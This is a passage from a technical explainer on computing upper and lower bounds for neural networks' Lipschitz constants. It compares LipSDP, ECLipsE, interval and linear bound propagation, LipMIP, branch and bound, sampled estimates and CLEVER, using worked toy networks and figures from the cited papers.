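16δ² − (v₁ − v₂ − 4δ)² − 2(v₁ + v₂)²,

which is at most 16δ². So ρ = 16 and the bound is 4, no better than the product bound. No other multipliers can improve it. The changes v₁ = 2δ and v₂ = −2δ satisfy both quadratic inequalities, and together they change the output by 4δ. They would require both neurons to be on at once, which can't happen because 2x and −2x are never both positive. LipSDP has one inequality per neuron and none that rules out this combination.

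Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, and reported that the resulting bounds almost coincide with a simple lower bound. However, network A is a counterexample to the lemma behind the coupled version. The lemma implies that (v₁ − v₂)² ≤ (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂) for any two ReLUs in a layer. When x goes from 0 to 1 in network A, both neurons' inputs rise by 2, so the right side is 0. The first neuron's output rises by 2 and the second's stays the same, so the left side is 4. With coupled multipliers, the matrix condition holds for network A with ρ as close to zero as we like, which would falsely imply that the network is constant. A valid certificate should therefore use one multiplier per neuron, as Kuang and colleagues do. All LipSDP figures for the example networks here use that version.

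LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Fazlyab and colleagues show how to convert the bound to other norms, but the conversion can loosen it. For an image with 784 pixels, converting to the ℓ∞ norm on inputs multiplies the bound by √784 = 28. This is exact for a function that sums all the pixels, whose constant is 28 in the Euclidean norm and 784 in the ℓ∞ norm. For a function that multiplies one pixel by 100, the converted bound is 2,800, although the true constant is 100 in both norms.

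### ECLipsE

For a deeper network, LipSDP combines the inequalities from every layer into one large matrix, with a row for each input and each hidden neuron. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 984 rows. The computation needed to solve the program grows quickly with the size of the network. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest using a single multiplier for each layer, which saves time but makes the bound somewhat less accurate.

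ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, uses the same inequalities but handles the layers one at a time. It starts with the ordinary squared length of the input change. At each hidden layer it chooses that layer's multipliers and constructs a new way of measuring squared length, a metric, for the changes leaving the layer. The construction guarantees that the new squared length is no larger than the previous one. For the ReLU, the metric after layer k is

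Mₖ = Λₖ − ¼ ΛₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

where Λₖ is the diagonal matrix of the layer's multipliers and M₀ is the identity matrix. After the last hidden layer, ECLipsE compares the final metric with the output weights to get the bound.

Network A has only one hidden layer, so ECLipsE needs only one step. As the two multipliers approach 1/2, the squared length of the hidden change approaches ¼(v₁ − v₂)², which the construction guarantees is at most δ². Since v₁ − v₂ is the change in the output, the output changes by at most 2δ, the same bound that LipSDP gives. In a deeper network, ECLipsE fixes the early multipliers before it reaches the later layers, while LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together, so the ECLipsE bound can never be smaller than the best LipSDP bound.

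Kuang and colleagues tested ECLipsE on a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs that classifies MNIST digits. In the current version of their paper, the product bound is 26.78 and the ECLipsE bound is 17.88, about a third lower. ECLipsE took 4 minutes 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. They used their own implementation of ECLipsE, so the time depends partly on their code and solver settings. Xu and Sivaranjani, who developed ECLipsE, are coauthors of the paper, which makes a careless implementation less likely. Without the true Lipschitz constant, we can't tell how loose the 17.88 bound still is.

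### Dead neurons

A neuron is dead if its output stays the same for every input. Kuang and colleagues give a two-step example:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant from x to z is 0, but the product bound is 1000 × 1000, or one million. LipSDP also gives one million because its inequalities allow both ReLUs to have slope 1.

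In the earlier version of their paper, Kuang and colleagues planted a similar dead neuron in an MNIST network before training it. The trained network classified 97.58% of test images correctly. Its product bound was 30,061, and its ECLipsE bound, which took about 20 minutes to compute, was 6,756. The largest ratio of output change to input change they found was 19.59, so the ECLipsE bound was up to 345 times too high and the product bound up to 1,534 times. Because they planted the neuron, the experiment shows that ordinary training can leave a dead neuron in place, but not that it often creates one this damaging.

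### Biases

The product bound and LipSDP both leave out the biases, even though these can greatly change the true constant. The biases determine where each neuron switches on, and so whether the neurons' slopes add up or cancel out.

Kuang and colleagues construct a network with d ReLUs that all have input weight 1 and whose output weights alternate between −1 and 1. If d = 100 and the biases are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, the neurons switch on one after another as x increases. Their slopes cancel in pairs, so the overall slope never exceeds 1 in size. If the biases are instead 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, only the 50 neurons with output weight −1 are on between x = −1 and x = 1, and the slope there is −50.

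The two networks have the same weights, so they have the same bounds. The product bound is 100 and the LipSDP bound is 50 for both, while their true Lipschitz constants are 1 and 50. If several such blocks are stacked, their looseness can multiply, so the error can grow exponentially with depth.

The product bound can be even looser for activation functions that oscillate. The function sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere because the two waves cancel, but its product bound is 2. By contrast, biases don't affect the global constant of the two-layer input-convex networks discussed above. Their output weights are all positive, and the biases become negligible far enough from the origin, so every corner of the zonotope occurs as a gradient somewhere.

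Methods that bound the Lipschitz constant over a limited region of inputs can use the biases to prove that certain neurons stay on or off there. Over all inputs, nearly every neuron switches somewhere, so using the biases tightens the bound much less.

### Rescaling

Rescaling a network's weights can also change the product bound without changing the network's function. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weights by c leaves every output of the network the same.

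Take network A with c = 100 for its first neuron:

A(x) = 0.01 ReLU(200x) − ReLU(2x − 2).

Rescaling network A raises the first layer's norm from √8 to about 200 but lowers the last layer's norm only from √2 to about 1. The product bound therefore rises from 4 to about 200, although the network's output for each input is unchanged. Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version whose product bound is as large as we like. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron still gives a bound of 2 after the rescaling because the multipliers can compensate for it, but the version with one multiplier per layer cannot compensate.

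The engineer can also lower the bound by searching for the rescaling factors that minimize it. Kuang and colleagues did this for the MNIST network with a standard optimizer, using one factor for each of its 200 hidden neurons. The product bound fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, about a tenth of the time ECLipsE took. They conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. The share is 54% if the improvement is measured as a difference between bounds, and just under half if it is measured as a ratio. They add that the remaining gap between the rescaled bound and ECLipsE's nearly disappears for some networks, such as those trained with adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

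Rescaling doesn't always help. Network A's original weights are already balanced, and no choice of factors brings its product bound below 4, while LipSDP gives a bound of 2. For networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, we can't rescale the neurons without changing the outputs. But Kuang and colleagues show that we can still use the same factors to calculate the bound if the activation's slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

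### Comparing two upper bounds

These are the true constants and bounds for the example networks:

| Network | True constant | Product bound | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A with its first neuron rescaled | 2 | about 200 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two ReLUs, the second one dead | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 ReLUs, biases 1 to 100 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 ReLUs, biases alternating 1 and −1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

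A smaller upper bound is a stronger guarantee, but the network that has it is not necessarily more stable. LipSDP's bound for A is half its bound for B, although their Lipschitz constants are equal. Its bounds for the two networks with 100 ReLUs are the same, although one network's constant is 50 times the other's.

Two Lipschitz bounds can differ only because they were computed with different methods. One supplier might quote the product bound of 26.78 and another the ECLipsE bound of 17.88 for the same MNIST network. For a prediction with a margin of 5, the certified radius would be 0.13 with the first bound and 0.20 with the second. An engineer comparing two networks can avoid this problem by using the same method for both. If that method is the product bound, the engineer should minimize it over rescalings first, because otherwise the result depends on how each network distributes its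 weights between layers.

Looseness matters less when the requirement is a fixed limit, such as the valve controller's 4 points per bar, because any upper bound below the limit is enough to show that the network meets it. If the product bound is 10, the engineer can try rescaling, then ECLipsE, then LipSDP, and use the smallest result, since all of them are valid upper bounds. Even if every bound exceeds the limit, the network may still meet it.

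To prove that one network has a smaller constant than another, the engineer needs an upper bound for the first and a lower bound for the second. One pair of inputs to the second network is enough if its ratio of output change to input change exceeds the first network's upper bound. The earlier version of the paper by Kuang and colleagues has an example with two MNIST networks of the same shape. They trained one to keep its product bound small, and that bound is 3.31. They trained the other normally and found two inputs with a ratio of 48.0. The first network's constant is therefore at least 14 times smaller, although neither constant is known exactly.

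## Gradient-norm bounds over a limited region

A bound over a limited region can use the biases, which the product bound and LipSDP ignore, to determine which neurons stay on or off throughout the region. The slopes of those neurons are then known, which narrows the range of possible gradients and often gives a much smaller bound.

### The interval method

The simplest method carries intervals through the network, first forwards to bound the neurons' values and then backwards to bound the derivative. For a ReLU network with one output, the steps are as follows.

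1. **Choose a region.** A box is the easiest shape, with a lowest and a highest value for each input.
2. **Bound each neuron's input.** Suppose the values entering a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r. A neuron with weights w and bias b then receives a value between w·c + b − |w|·r and w·c + b + |w|·r, where |w| is w with the minus signs removed. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the interval for the neuron's output, which feeds the next layer.
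3. **Mark each ReLU.** If the neuron's input never falls below 0, the ReLU is always on and its slope is 1. If the input never rises above 0, the ReLU is always off and its slope is 0. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and its slope may be anything from 0 to 1.
4. **Work backwards.** The output weights are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the last hidden layer. An always-on neuron passes its derivative back unchanged, and an always-off neuron passes back 0. If the derivative at an undecided neuron lies between p and q, the neuron passes back the interval from min(p, 0) to max(q, 0). Multiplying these intervals by the layer's weights and adding them up gives the intervals for the layer before. Repeat until you reach the inputs.
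5. **Bound the norm.** For each input, take the larger absolute value of the two ends of its interval. The norm of this list is an upper bound on the gradient norm.

For example, if the derivative for one input lies between −1 and 3 and the derivative for another lies between −2 and 1, their largest possible absolute values are 3 and 2. For input changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the gradient is measured in the ℓ1 norm, so the bound is 3 + 2 = 5. For Euclidean changes, the bound is √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.6. Because a box is convex, each bound is also an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant in the corresponding norm.

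Network A computes A(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 2) on inputs from 0.5 to 2. The first neuron's input runs from 1 to 4, so that neuron is always on. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 2, so it can be on or off. The first neuron adds 2 to the gradient and the second subtracts between 0 and 2, so the gradient lies between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is exact because the slope is 2 between 0.5 and 1.

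The method does worse on network B, B(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x), for inputs from −1 to 1. Both neurons' inputs run from −2 to 2, so both are undecided. Each can contribute between 0 and 2 to the gradient, so the bound is 4, although the true value is 2. The bound is too high because the intervals don't record that one neuron is off whenever the other is on.

Splitting the region at 0 fixes this. From 0 to 1, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the gradient is 2. From −1 to 0, the first is off and the second on, and the gradient is again 2. The larger of the two bounds holds for the whole region, because along a straight line between any two inputs, the output changes no faster within each piece than that piece's bound allows.

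The interval method also resolves two cases from the previous section in which LipSDP failed. In the two-ReLU network, it marks the dead neuron as always off and returns 0, where LipSDP gives one million. In the second case, LipSDP gives 50 for both networks with 100 ReLUs. On inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, the interval method gives the exact value for each network. This is 0 for the network with biases from 1 to 100, because every neuron is on and the slopes cancel, and 50 for the network with alternating biases.

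### Linear bounds instead of plain intervals

Plain intervals treat quantities as independent even when they depend on the same input. On inputs from 1.5 to 2.5, network A's two neurons output 2x and 2x − 2, with intervals of 3 to 5 and 1 to 3. Subtracting these intervals gives a range of 0 to 4 for the difference, A(x), but A(x) is always 2. If a later neuron received A(x) − 1, the interval method would mark it as undecided, even though its input is always 1.

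Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each neuron's value between two linear functions. Here it subtracts 2x − 2 from 2x symbolically, so the x cancels. For an undecided ReLU whose input z runs from −1.5 to 1.5, the upper function is the line 0.5z + 0.75, which meets the ReLU at both ends of that range. The lower function can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

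Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, apply the same idea to the backward pass. At an undecided neuron, the method has to bound the product sJ, where J is the derivative arriving from later layers and s is the neuron's slope, between 0 and 1. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, a plain interval for sJ is also −1.5 to 1.5, whatever J is. Shi and colleagues instead use

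0.5J − 0.75 ≤ sJ ≤ 0.5J + 0.75,

which halves the gap between the two limits. They prove that no other pair of straight lines gives tighter limits.

Keeping J in the formula allows later terms to cancel. Suppose two neurons have the same outgoing weights, so both receive the same J, and their input weights are 1 and −1. If the first neuron is undecided and the second is always on, the gradient is sJ − J. Plain intervals bound this gradient between −3 and 3. With the linear limits, it is at most 0.5J + 0.75 − J = 0.75 − 0.5J, which never exceeds 1.5. The same argument shows that the gradient never falls below −1.5.

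RecurJac, an earlier method for bounding the Jacobian, uses plain intervals for these undecided products, and Shi and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method. They compared the two on image classifiers, averaging the bounds over regions centered on each of 100 test images. For a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the product bound was about 365 million and the RecurJac bound was 12.5 million. The linear version gave 1.05 million, in 30 seconds per image.

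Even the smallest of these bounds has little practical use. In the ℓ∞ norm, a margin of 10 and a constant of 1.05 million give a certified radius of about 0.000005, while the smallest change to an 8-bit pixel is 0.004. Shi and colleagues also report that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult for their method. They bound only the ℓ∞ constant and warn that their approach may give much looser bounds for the Euclidean norm.

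The intervals for the gradient also show its sign, which the norm discards. Shi and colleagues used these signs to study a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its whole range in the data and held the others fixed. They proved that the score for high income always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of the people, and with age for 40. An engineer could use the same method to check that a valve controller never closes the valve as pressure rises.

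### Exact computation

There are at most 2ᵏ on-off combinations of k undecided neurons, and the local constant is the largest gradient norm among the combinations that some input in the region produces. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, turns this search into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Each undecided neuron gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, the constraints

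z ≤ ua and z ≥ l(1 − a)

force z to be at least 0 when a = 1 and at most 0 when a = 0. The backward pass needs the product y = aJ, where J lies between p and q. Multiplying two variables isn't linear, but four linear inequalities have the same effect:

pa ≤ y ≤ qa and J − q(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ J − p(1 − a).

The second pair forces y = J when a = 1, and the first pair forces y = 0 when a = 0. The solver then maximizes the gradient norm. For network A on inputs from 0.5 to 2, only the second neuron needs a variable, and the gradient is 2 − 2a. The solver sets a = 0, which is possible for any x in this range up to 1, and returns a maximum norm of 2.

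For network B on inputs from −1 to 1, the program incorrectly returns 4. The program allows the first neuron to count as on when x ≥ 0 and the second when x ≤ 0, so both can count as on at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis's theorem excludes networks with such coinciding kinks, which are rare. If the second neuron's bias were −0.01, for instance, the two conditions could not both hold, and the program would correctly return 2.

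Jordan and Dimakis also prove that the constant is hard to approximate in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

Exact values made it possible to measure how loose other methods are. The first column below is for small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, in boxes of radius 0.1. The second is for networks with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, trained on artificial data, over the whole box from 0 to 1. FastLip is the predecessor of RecurJac. The linear program is LipMIP with each a allowed to take any value from 0 to 1.

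| Method | Excess over exact value, small boxes | Excess over exact value, whole unit box |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 39% | 362% |
| FastLip | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP, converted to the ℓ∞ norm | 114% | 39% |
| Product bound, converted to the ℓ∞ norm | 213% | 997% |

The local methods give tighter bounds in the small boxes, and LipSDP gives a tighter bound in the large one. Region size is probably part of the reason, since a larger region leaves the state of more neurons undetermined. But the networks also differ, and so does the factor by which converting the Euclidean bounds loosens them, which is 28 for 784 inputs and about 3 for 10.

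LipMIP's running time rises steeply with depth. In tests by Shi and colleagues on networks with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer, it took 7 seconds for two layers and 382 seconds for four. With eight layers, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. A solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound, but for the eight-layer network that bound was 18,938, about 100 times the product bound of 181.

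### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeatedly splits whichever piece of the problem has the largest bound. Shi and colleagues split a piece by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for an undecided neuron, which they choose using a score that estimates how much the split will help. The engineer can stop at any time, and the largest bound among the remaining cases will be valid.

On the four-layer network, this method gave a bound of 12.36 after 16 seconds, close to the exact value of 12.32. On the eight-layer network, it gave 30.3 after a minute. LipBaB, which combines branch and bound with plain intervals, found the exact value for a small three-layer network in 3 seconds, compared with 16 for LipMIP. On the eight-layer network, however, LipBaB's bound was still 964 after a minute.

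Splitting on neurons sometimes helps less than splitting the inputs. Shi and colleagues describe each split as fixing one neuron as on or off and leaving the others unchanged. For network B, one resulting case has both neurons on and a bound of 4. No input produces that case, except at the kink at 0, but the method has to detect this before it can discard the case.

### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

For Euclidean distances, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend their layer-by-layer version of LipSDP to a limited region. The region is a ball with a chosen centre and radius δ. At each layer, the method

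1. runs the network at the centre of the ball to get each neuron's input there,
2. bounds how fast each neuron's input can change, using L = √(wM⁻¹wᵀ), where w is the neuron's row of weights and M is the metric ECLipsE has built from the earlier layers,
3. concludes that the neuron's input stays within δL of its value at the centre,
4. finds the smallest and largest slopes, α and β, that the activation function has over that range, and
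5. uses these limits to choose the layer's multipliers and build the next metric.

The narrower limits are α and β in the LipSDP inequality (v − αu)(v − βu) ≤ 0, where u and v are the changes in a neuron's input and output. For an always-on ReLU, α and β are both 1, so v must equal u. For an always-off ReLU, both are 0, so v must be 0.

In the ball with centre 2 and radius 0.5, the inputs to network A's two neurons are 4 and 2 at the centre. L is 2 for both, so the first input stays between 3 and 5 and the second between 1 and 3. Both neurons are therefore on throughout the ball and their contributions to the gradient cancel, so the bound is 0, which is the exact local constant. LipSDP's global bound for network A is 2.

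The slope limits must hold over the whole range. Xu and Sivaranjani's printed formula for tanh takes β from whichever end of the range is nearer 0. That β is too small if 0 lies strictly inside the range, because tanh is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1. Engineers using tanh should therefore calculate β from the definition in step 4.

The method has three main variants. The accurate variant uses one multiplier per neuron, the fast variant uses one per layer, and the closed-form variant replaces the optimization with a formula. To make the formula work, this last variant lowers every positive α to 0, so it does not use the fact that some neurons are always on.

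Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on random networks with five inputs. The running time grows roughly in proportion to depth. For 70 layers of 120 neurons, the accurate variant took 24 minutes on a laptop, the fast variant 6 minutes and the closed-form variant 3.4 seconds. For 25 layers of 60 neurons, the accurate variant took 36 seconds and gave a bound of 0.002 for a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP took 417 seconds and gave a global bound of 7.9.

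The local bound can be larger than the global one. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never raise the best bound if all the multipliers are chosen together. But their method chooses them one layer at a time, which can loosen the bound more than the narrower limits tighten it. In their tests on 20 smaller networks, the local bound from the method's accurate variant was below LipSDP's global bound for nine and above it for eleven. For a network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, the local bound was 35.0 and the global one 8.3. A global bound also holds in every region, so the engineer can compute both and keep the smaller.

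They also shrank the ball around a fixed centre, for networks with 128 neurons per layer and Leaky ReLU activations, whose slope for negative inputs is small and positive instead of 0.

| Radius | 5 layers, accurate | 5 layers, closed-form | 30 layers, accurate | 30 layers, closed-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 1,804,000 | 20,620,000 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 20.7 | 938,200 | 18,110,000 |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 84,710 | 11,970,000 |
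| 1/25 | 0.95 | 11.5 | 0.0090 | 6,010,000 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 10.9 | 0.0021 | 2,672,000 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.0015 | 600,800 |
| Gradient norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The gradient norm at the centre is a lower bound on the local constant. At the smallest radius, the accurate variant's upper bound matches the gradient norm to the reported precision, so the local constant is known almost exactly. The two match because no neuron switches in a small enough ball, so the network is linear there and has a single Jacobian. The closed-form variant does not converge in this way, and its bound for the deeper network in the smallest ball is still about 390 million times the gradient norm.

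### Choosing the region

The region has to contain every input the guarantee is meant to cover. For the valve controller, the box should extend beyond the operating range by the largest sensor error, so that it includes the measured pressures. The cost of a larger region is a looser bound. Shi and colleagues varied the radius for a network with 16 inputs, three layers and 64 neurons per hidden layer:

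| Radius | Exact | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | not finished | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | not finished | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

The product bound for this network is 33.02 and LipSDP's, converted to the ℓ∞ norm, is 27.27. Both are below the linear bound of 40.34 at radius 0.2, so restricting the region to that radius doesn't give a tighter bound without branching. Similarly, when Xu and Sivaranjani computed bounds for an ordinary MNIST classifier in regions centered on 20 digits, all 20 bounds were 78.71 at a radius of 1/2, but they ranged from 14.6 to 21.1 at a radius of 1/256.

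A region can also be too small, because the certified radius can't exceed the region's radius. For one digit in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, a ball of radius 1/2 gave a certified radius of 0.0115, and a ball of radius 1/32 gave 0.0145. Balls of radius 1/64 and 1/256 gave certified radii equal to their own, 0.0156 and 0.0039. All four certificates are valid, so the engineer can try several balls and keep the largest certified radius.

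For image classifiers, researchers usually compute bounds around test images, but these bounds don't cover inputs elsewhere. A box of radius 0.1 around a 28-by-28 image fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space of possible images. Real digits occupy only a small part of that space, but a new digit will still rarely match a test image to within 0.1 at every pixel. To get a guarantee for a new image, the engineer has to compute a bound around it after deployment.

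When a network has few inputs, bounds can be computed in advance for its whole operating range. Dividing the range of each of three sensors into 20 parts gives 8,000 boxes. In Jordan and Dimakis's tests, FastLip took about 0.002 seconds for each small MNIST network, and at that speed 8,000 boxes would take 16 seconds. The largest of the 8,000 bounds holds for the entire range. This is impossible for images, because even halving the range of each of 784 pixels gives about 10²³⁶ boxes.

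### Summarizing many local bounds

An engineer with thousands of local bounds for each of two networks has to reduce them to a few numbers, and the choice of summary can decide which network looks better. Suppose we divide the inputs from 0 to 10 into ten intervals of length 1. If we multiply network A's output by 1.5, the scaled network has slope 3 from 0 to 1 and slope 0 everywhere else, while network B has slope 2 throughout. The interval method finds these slopes exactly.

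| Summary of the ten bounds | Network A, scaled by 1.5 | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 2 |
| Median | 0 | 2 |

Network B has a lower maximum than the scaled network A but a higher mean and median. If no input error may change the output by more than 2.5 times the error's size, only the maximum matters, and only network B passes. If the engineer wants the output to be steady most of the time and all ten intervals are equally common in use, the scaled network A is better.

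The maximum is a guarantee for the whole range only if the regions cover it without gaps. Otherwise a gap can contain a steep stretch, such as network A's ramp between 0 and 1.

A mean or quantile of the bounds over test inputs is a statistical estimate. If 95% of the bounds around randomly chosen test inputs are below 5, the engineer can expect roughly the same share for new inputs of the same kind, but has no guarantee for any particular one. The mean is also sensitive to loose bounds. If 99 bounds are 0.01 and the hundredth is 84,700, the mean is about 847, while the median and the 95% quantile are both 0.01. The large bound may come from undecided neurons rather than from a steep network.

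## Estimates from sampled inputs

For a large image classifier, every proven bound may be too loose to use. The engineer can still measure the gradient norm at particular inputs, which works for networks of any size, but the result depends on which inputs the engineer picks.

### Maximum, average and search

The simplest estimate is the largest gradient norm over a set of test inputs. This is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and adding inputs can raise the estimate but never lower it. The average gradient norm over the same inputs estimates the network's typical sensitivity rather than its maximum.

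The valve controller described earlier has a Lipschitz constant of 100 because its output rises by 1 percentage point over a single stretch 0.01 bar wide. If pressures run from 0 to 10 bar, the stretch covers one thousandth of the range. A random pressure misses it with probability 0.999, so 1,000 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The largest and average sampled gradient norms are then both 0. About 4,600 samples would reduce the chance of missing the stretch to 1%, but the engineer can't calculate that number without knowing how narrow the stretch is.

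Random sampling is much more likely to miss a steep region when the network has many inputs. If a network has ten inputs and is steep only when each lies in a particular tenth of its range, the steep region fills one ten-billionth of the input space. A million random samples would almost certainly miss it.

The valve controller's true average slope is 0.1, because its output rises by 1 point over 10 bar. Even a perfect estimate of that average would be 1,000 times smaller than the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023) warn in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that the average alone can't support claims about the constant.

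The maximum and the average can also rank real networks differently. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018), Finlay, Calder and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary network had a maximum of 13.70 and an average of 0.37. A network trained with a penalty on steep gradients had a lower maximum, 8.93, but a higher average, 0.47.

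A search can target steep regions directly rather than rely on samples landing in them. Projected gradient ascent, for example, adjusts a pair of inputs step by step to increase the ratio of output distance to input distance. If a step takes an input outside the allowed region, the method moves it back to the edge. For ReLU networks the search has to use pairs, because the gradient norm is constant within each linear piece and so gives no direction to follow.

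On network A, a search might start from the inputs 0.9 and 1.5, which give outputs of 1.8 and 2, a ratio of 1/3. Moving the second input down to 1 raises the ratio to 2, the true constant. But a search that starts from 1.2 and 1.5 stalls, because both outputs are 2 and small steps leave the ratio at 0. A search therefore also gives only a lower bound.

Recent papers still estimate Lipschitz constants from sampled inputs. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) calls adversarial search for these constants common practice and applies projected gradient ascent to a model that traces lines. For each of 50 problem lengths, it reports the largest ratio of output change to input change found over 30 test cases. The values level off at around 400 for the longer problems, with a maximum of 580. This supports the assumption that the constant stays bounded as problems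 get longer, but doesn't prove it. *Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail* (2026) estimates the constant by taking the maximum of local estimates at sampled validation points.

### How representative the samples are

Random samples support a statement about typical inputs. If more than 0.3% of inputs had a gradient norm above some value, the chance that 1,000 independent samples would include none of them is less than 5%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of inputs from the same distribution have a gradient norm above the largest one sampled. This result doesn't limit how large the gradient norm can be for the remaining 0.3%, and it doesn't apply to inputs from a different distribution.

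The choice of inputs can greatly affect the estimate, even for softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and compares this with ratios measured at randomly perturbed inputs. With two classes, the gradient norm reaches 1/2 when both probabilities are 0.5, but it is only about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. An engineer who sampled only predictions with probabilities near 0.99 and 0.01 would underestimate the constant by a factor of about 25.

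Networks also tend to be steeper at attacked images than at ordinary ones. When Finlay and colleagues rejected every image where the gradient norm exceeded 2.45, they rejected only 6% of unaltered test images, but 96% of the images altered by one standard attack and all of those altered by two others. However, Khromov and Singh found that adding attacked images to their sample raised the maximum only slightly. The two results are compatible because an attack can move a typical image to a point where the network is steeper, but no steeper than it already is at some unaltered image.

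### CLEVER

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how much steeper the network gets beyond the sampled points. They called their method CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

1. Choose an input, a rival class and a ball of radius R around the input. Let g be the top class's score minus the rival's.
2. Draw random points in the ball and compute the gradient norm of g at each.
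3. Keep the largest norm and repeat for many batches. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points, which takes 512,000 gradients for each rival class.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. It gives a maximum below y the probability exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) when y is less than a, and 1 otherwise. The endpoint a is thus the largest possible value, while b and c set the spread and shape. The fit picks the values of a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.
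5. Divide the value of g at the input by a. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.
6. To cover every rival class, repeat the procedure for each and take the lowest score.

If g is 4 at the input, the largest sampled norm is 9 and the fitted endpoint is 10, the score is 4/10 = 0.4. Using the largest sampled norm instead of the endpoint would give 0.44. The score would be a certified radius if it used a proven local constant, but the fitted endpoint may be above or below the true constant, so the score is not certified.

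The reverse Weibull comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of independent samples, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a distribution as the number of samples grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit, as the gradient norm must. The theorem's condition does not strictly hold for ReLU networks, because their gradients take only finitely many values in the ball, so nearly all sufficiently large batches would have the same maximum.

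For nearly all images, Weng and colleagues tested the fitted curve and could not reject it. The test checks only whether the curve matches the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a steep region that every sample missed.

They also compared the scores with the changes that a strong attack needed to turn each image into a randomly chosen class. These are averages in the Euclidean norm:

| Network | Distance the attack needed | CLEVER score | Score from slopes between pairs |
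|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 37.531 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | not computed |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | not computed |

A valid certified radius cannot exceed the distance of a successful attack. For the network with bounded ReLUs, the average score is above the average attack distance, so the score was too high for some images. A bounded ReLU's output stops rising once it reaches a fixed value, and the extra flat regions this creates may explain the error. For Inception-v3, the score was too high for 23% of images, compared with 2% for ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues say that the excess for Inception-v3 was fairly small.

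The last column uses an older method by Wood and Zhang, which fits the same distribution to the steepest slopes between random pairs of points. Two random points in a high-dimensional ball are usually far apart, so the slope between them averages out any steep stretch. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still lists this method as an option for controllers that learn by trial and error within safe limits. If the method underestimates the constant, an unsafe action could appear safe.

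### Networks that hide their gradients

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample adds a first layer that rounds every pixel up to the nearest 1/255. The rounded image looks the same, and the network remains just as easy to fool. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is 0 and the CLEVER score takes its highest possible value, R.

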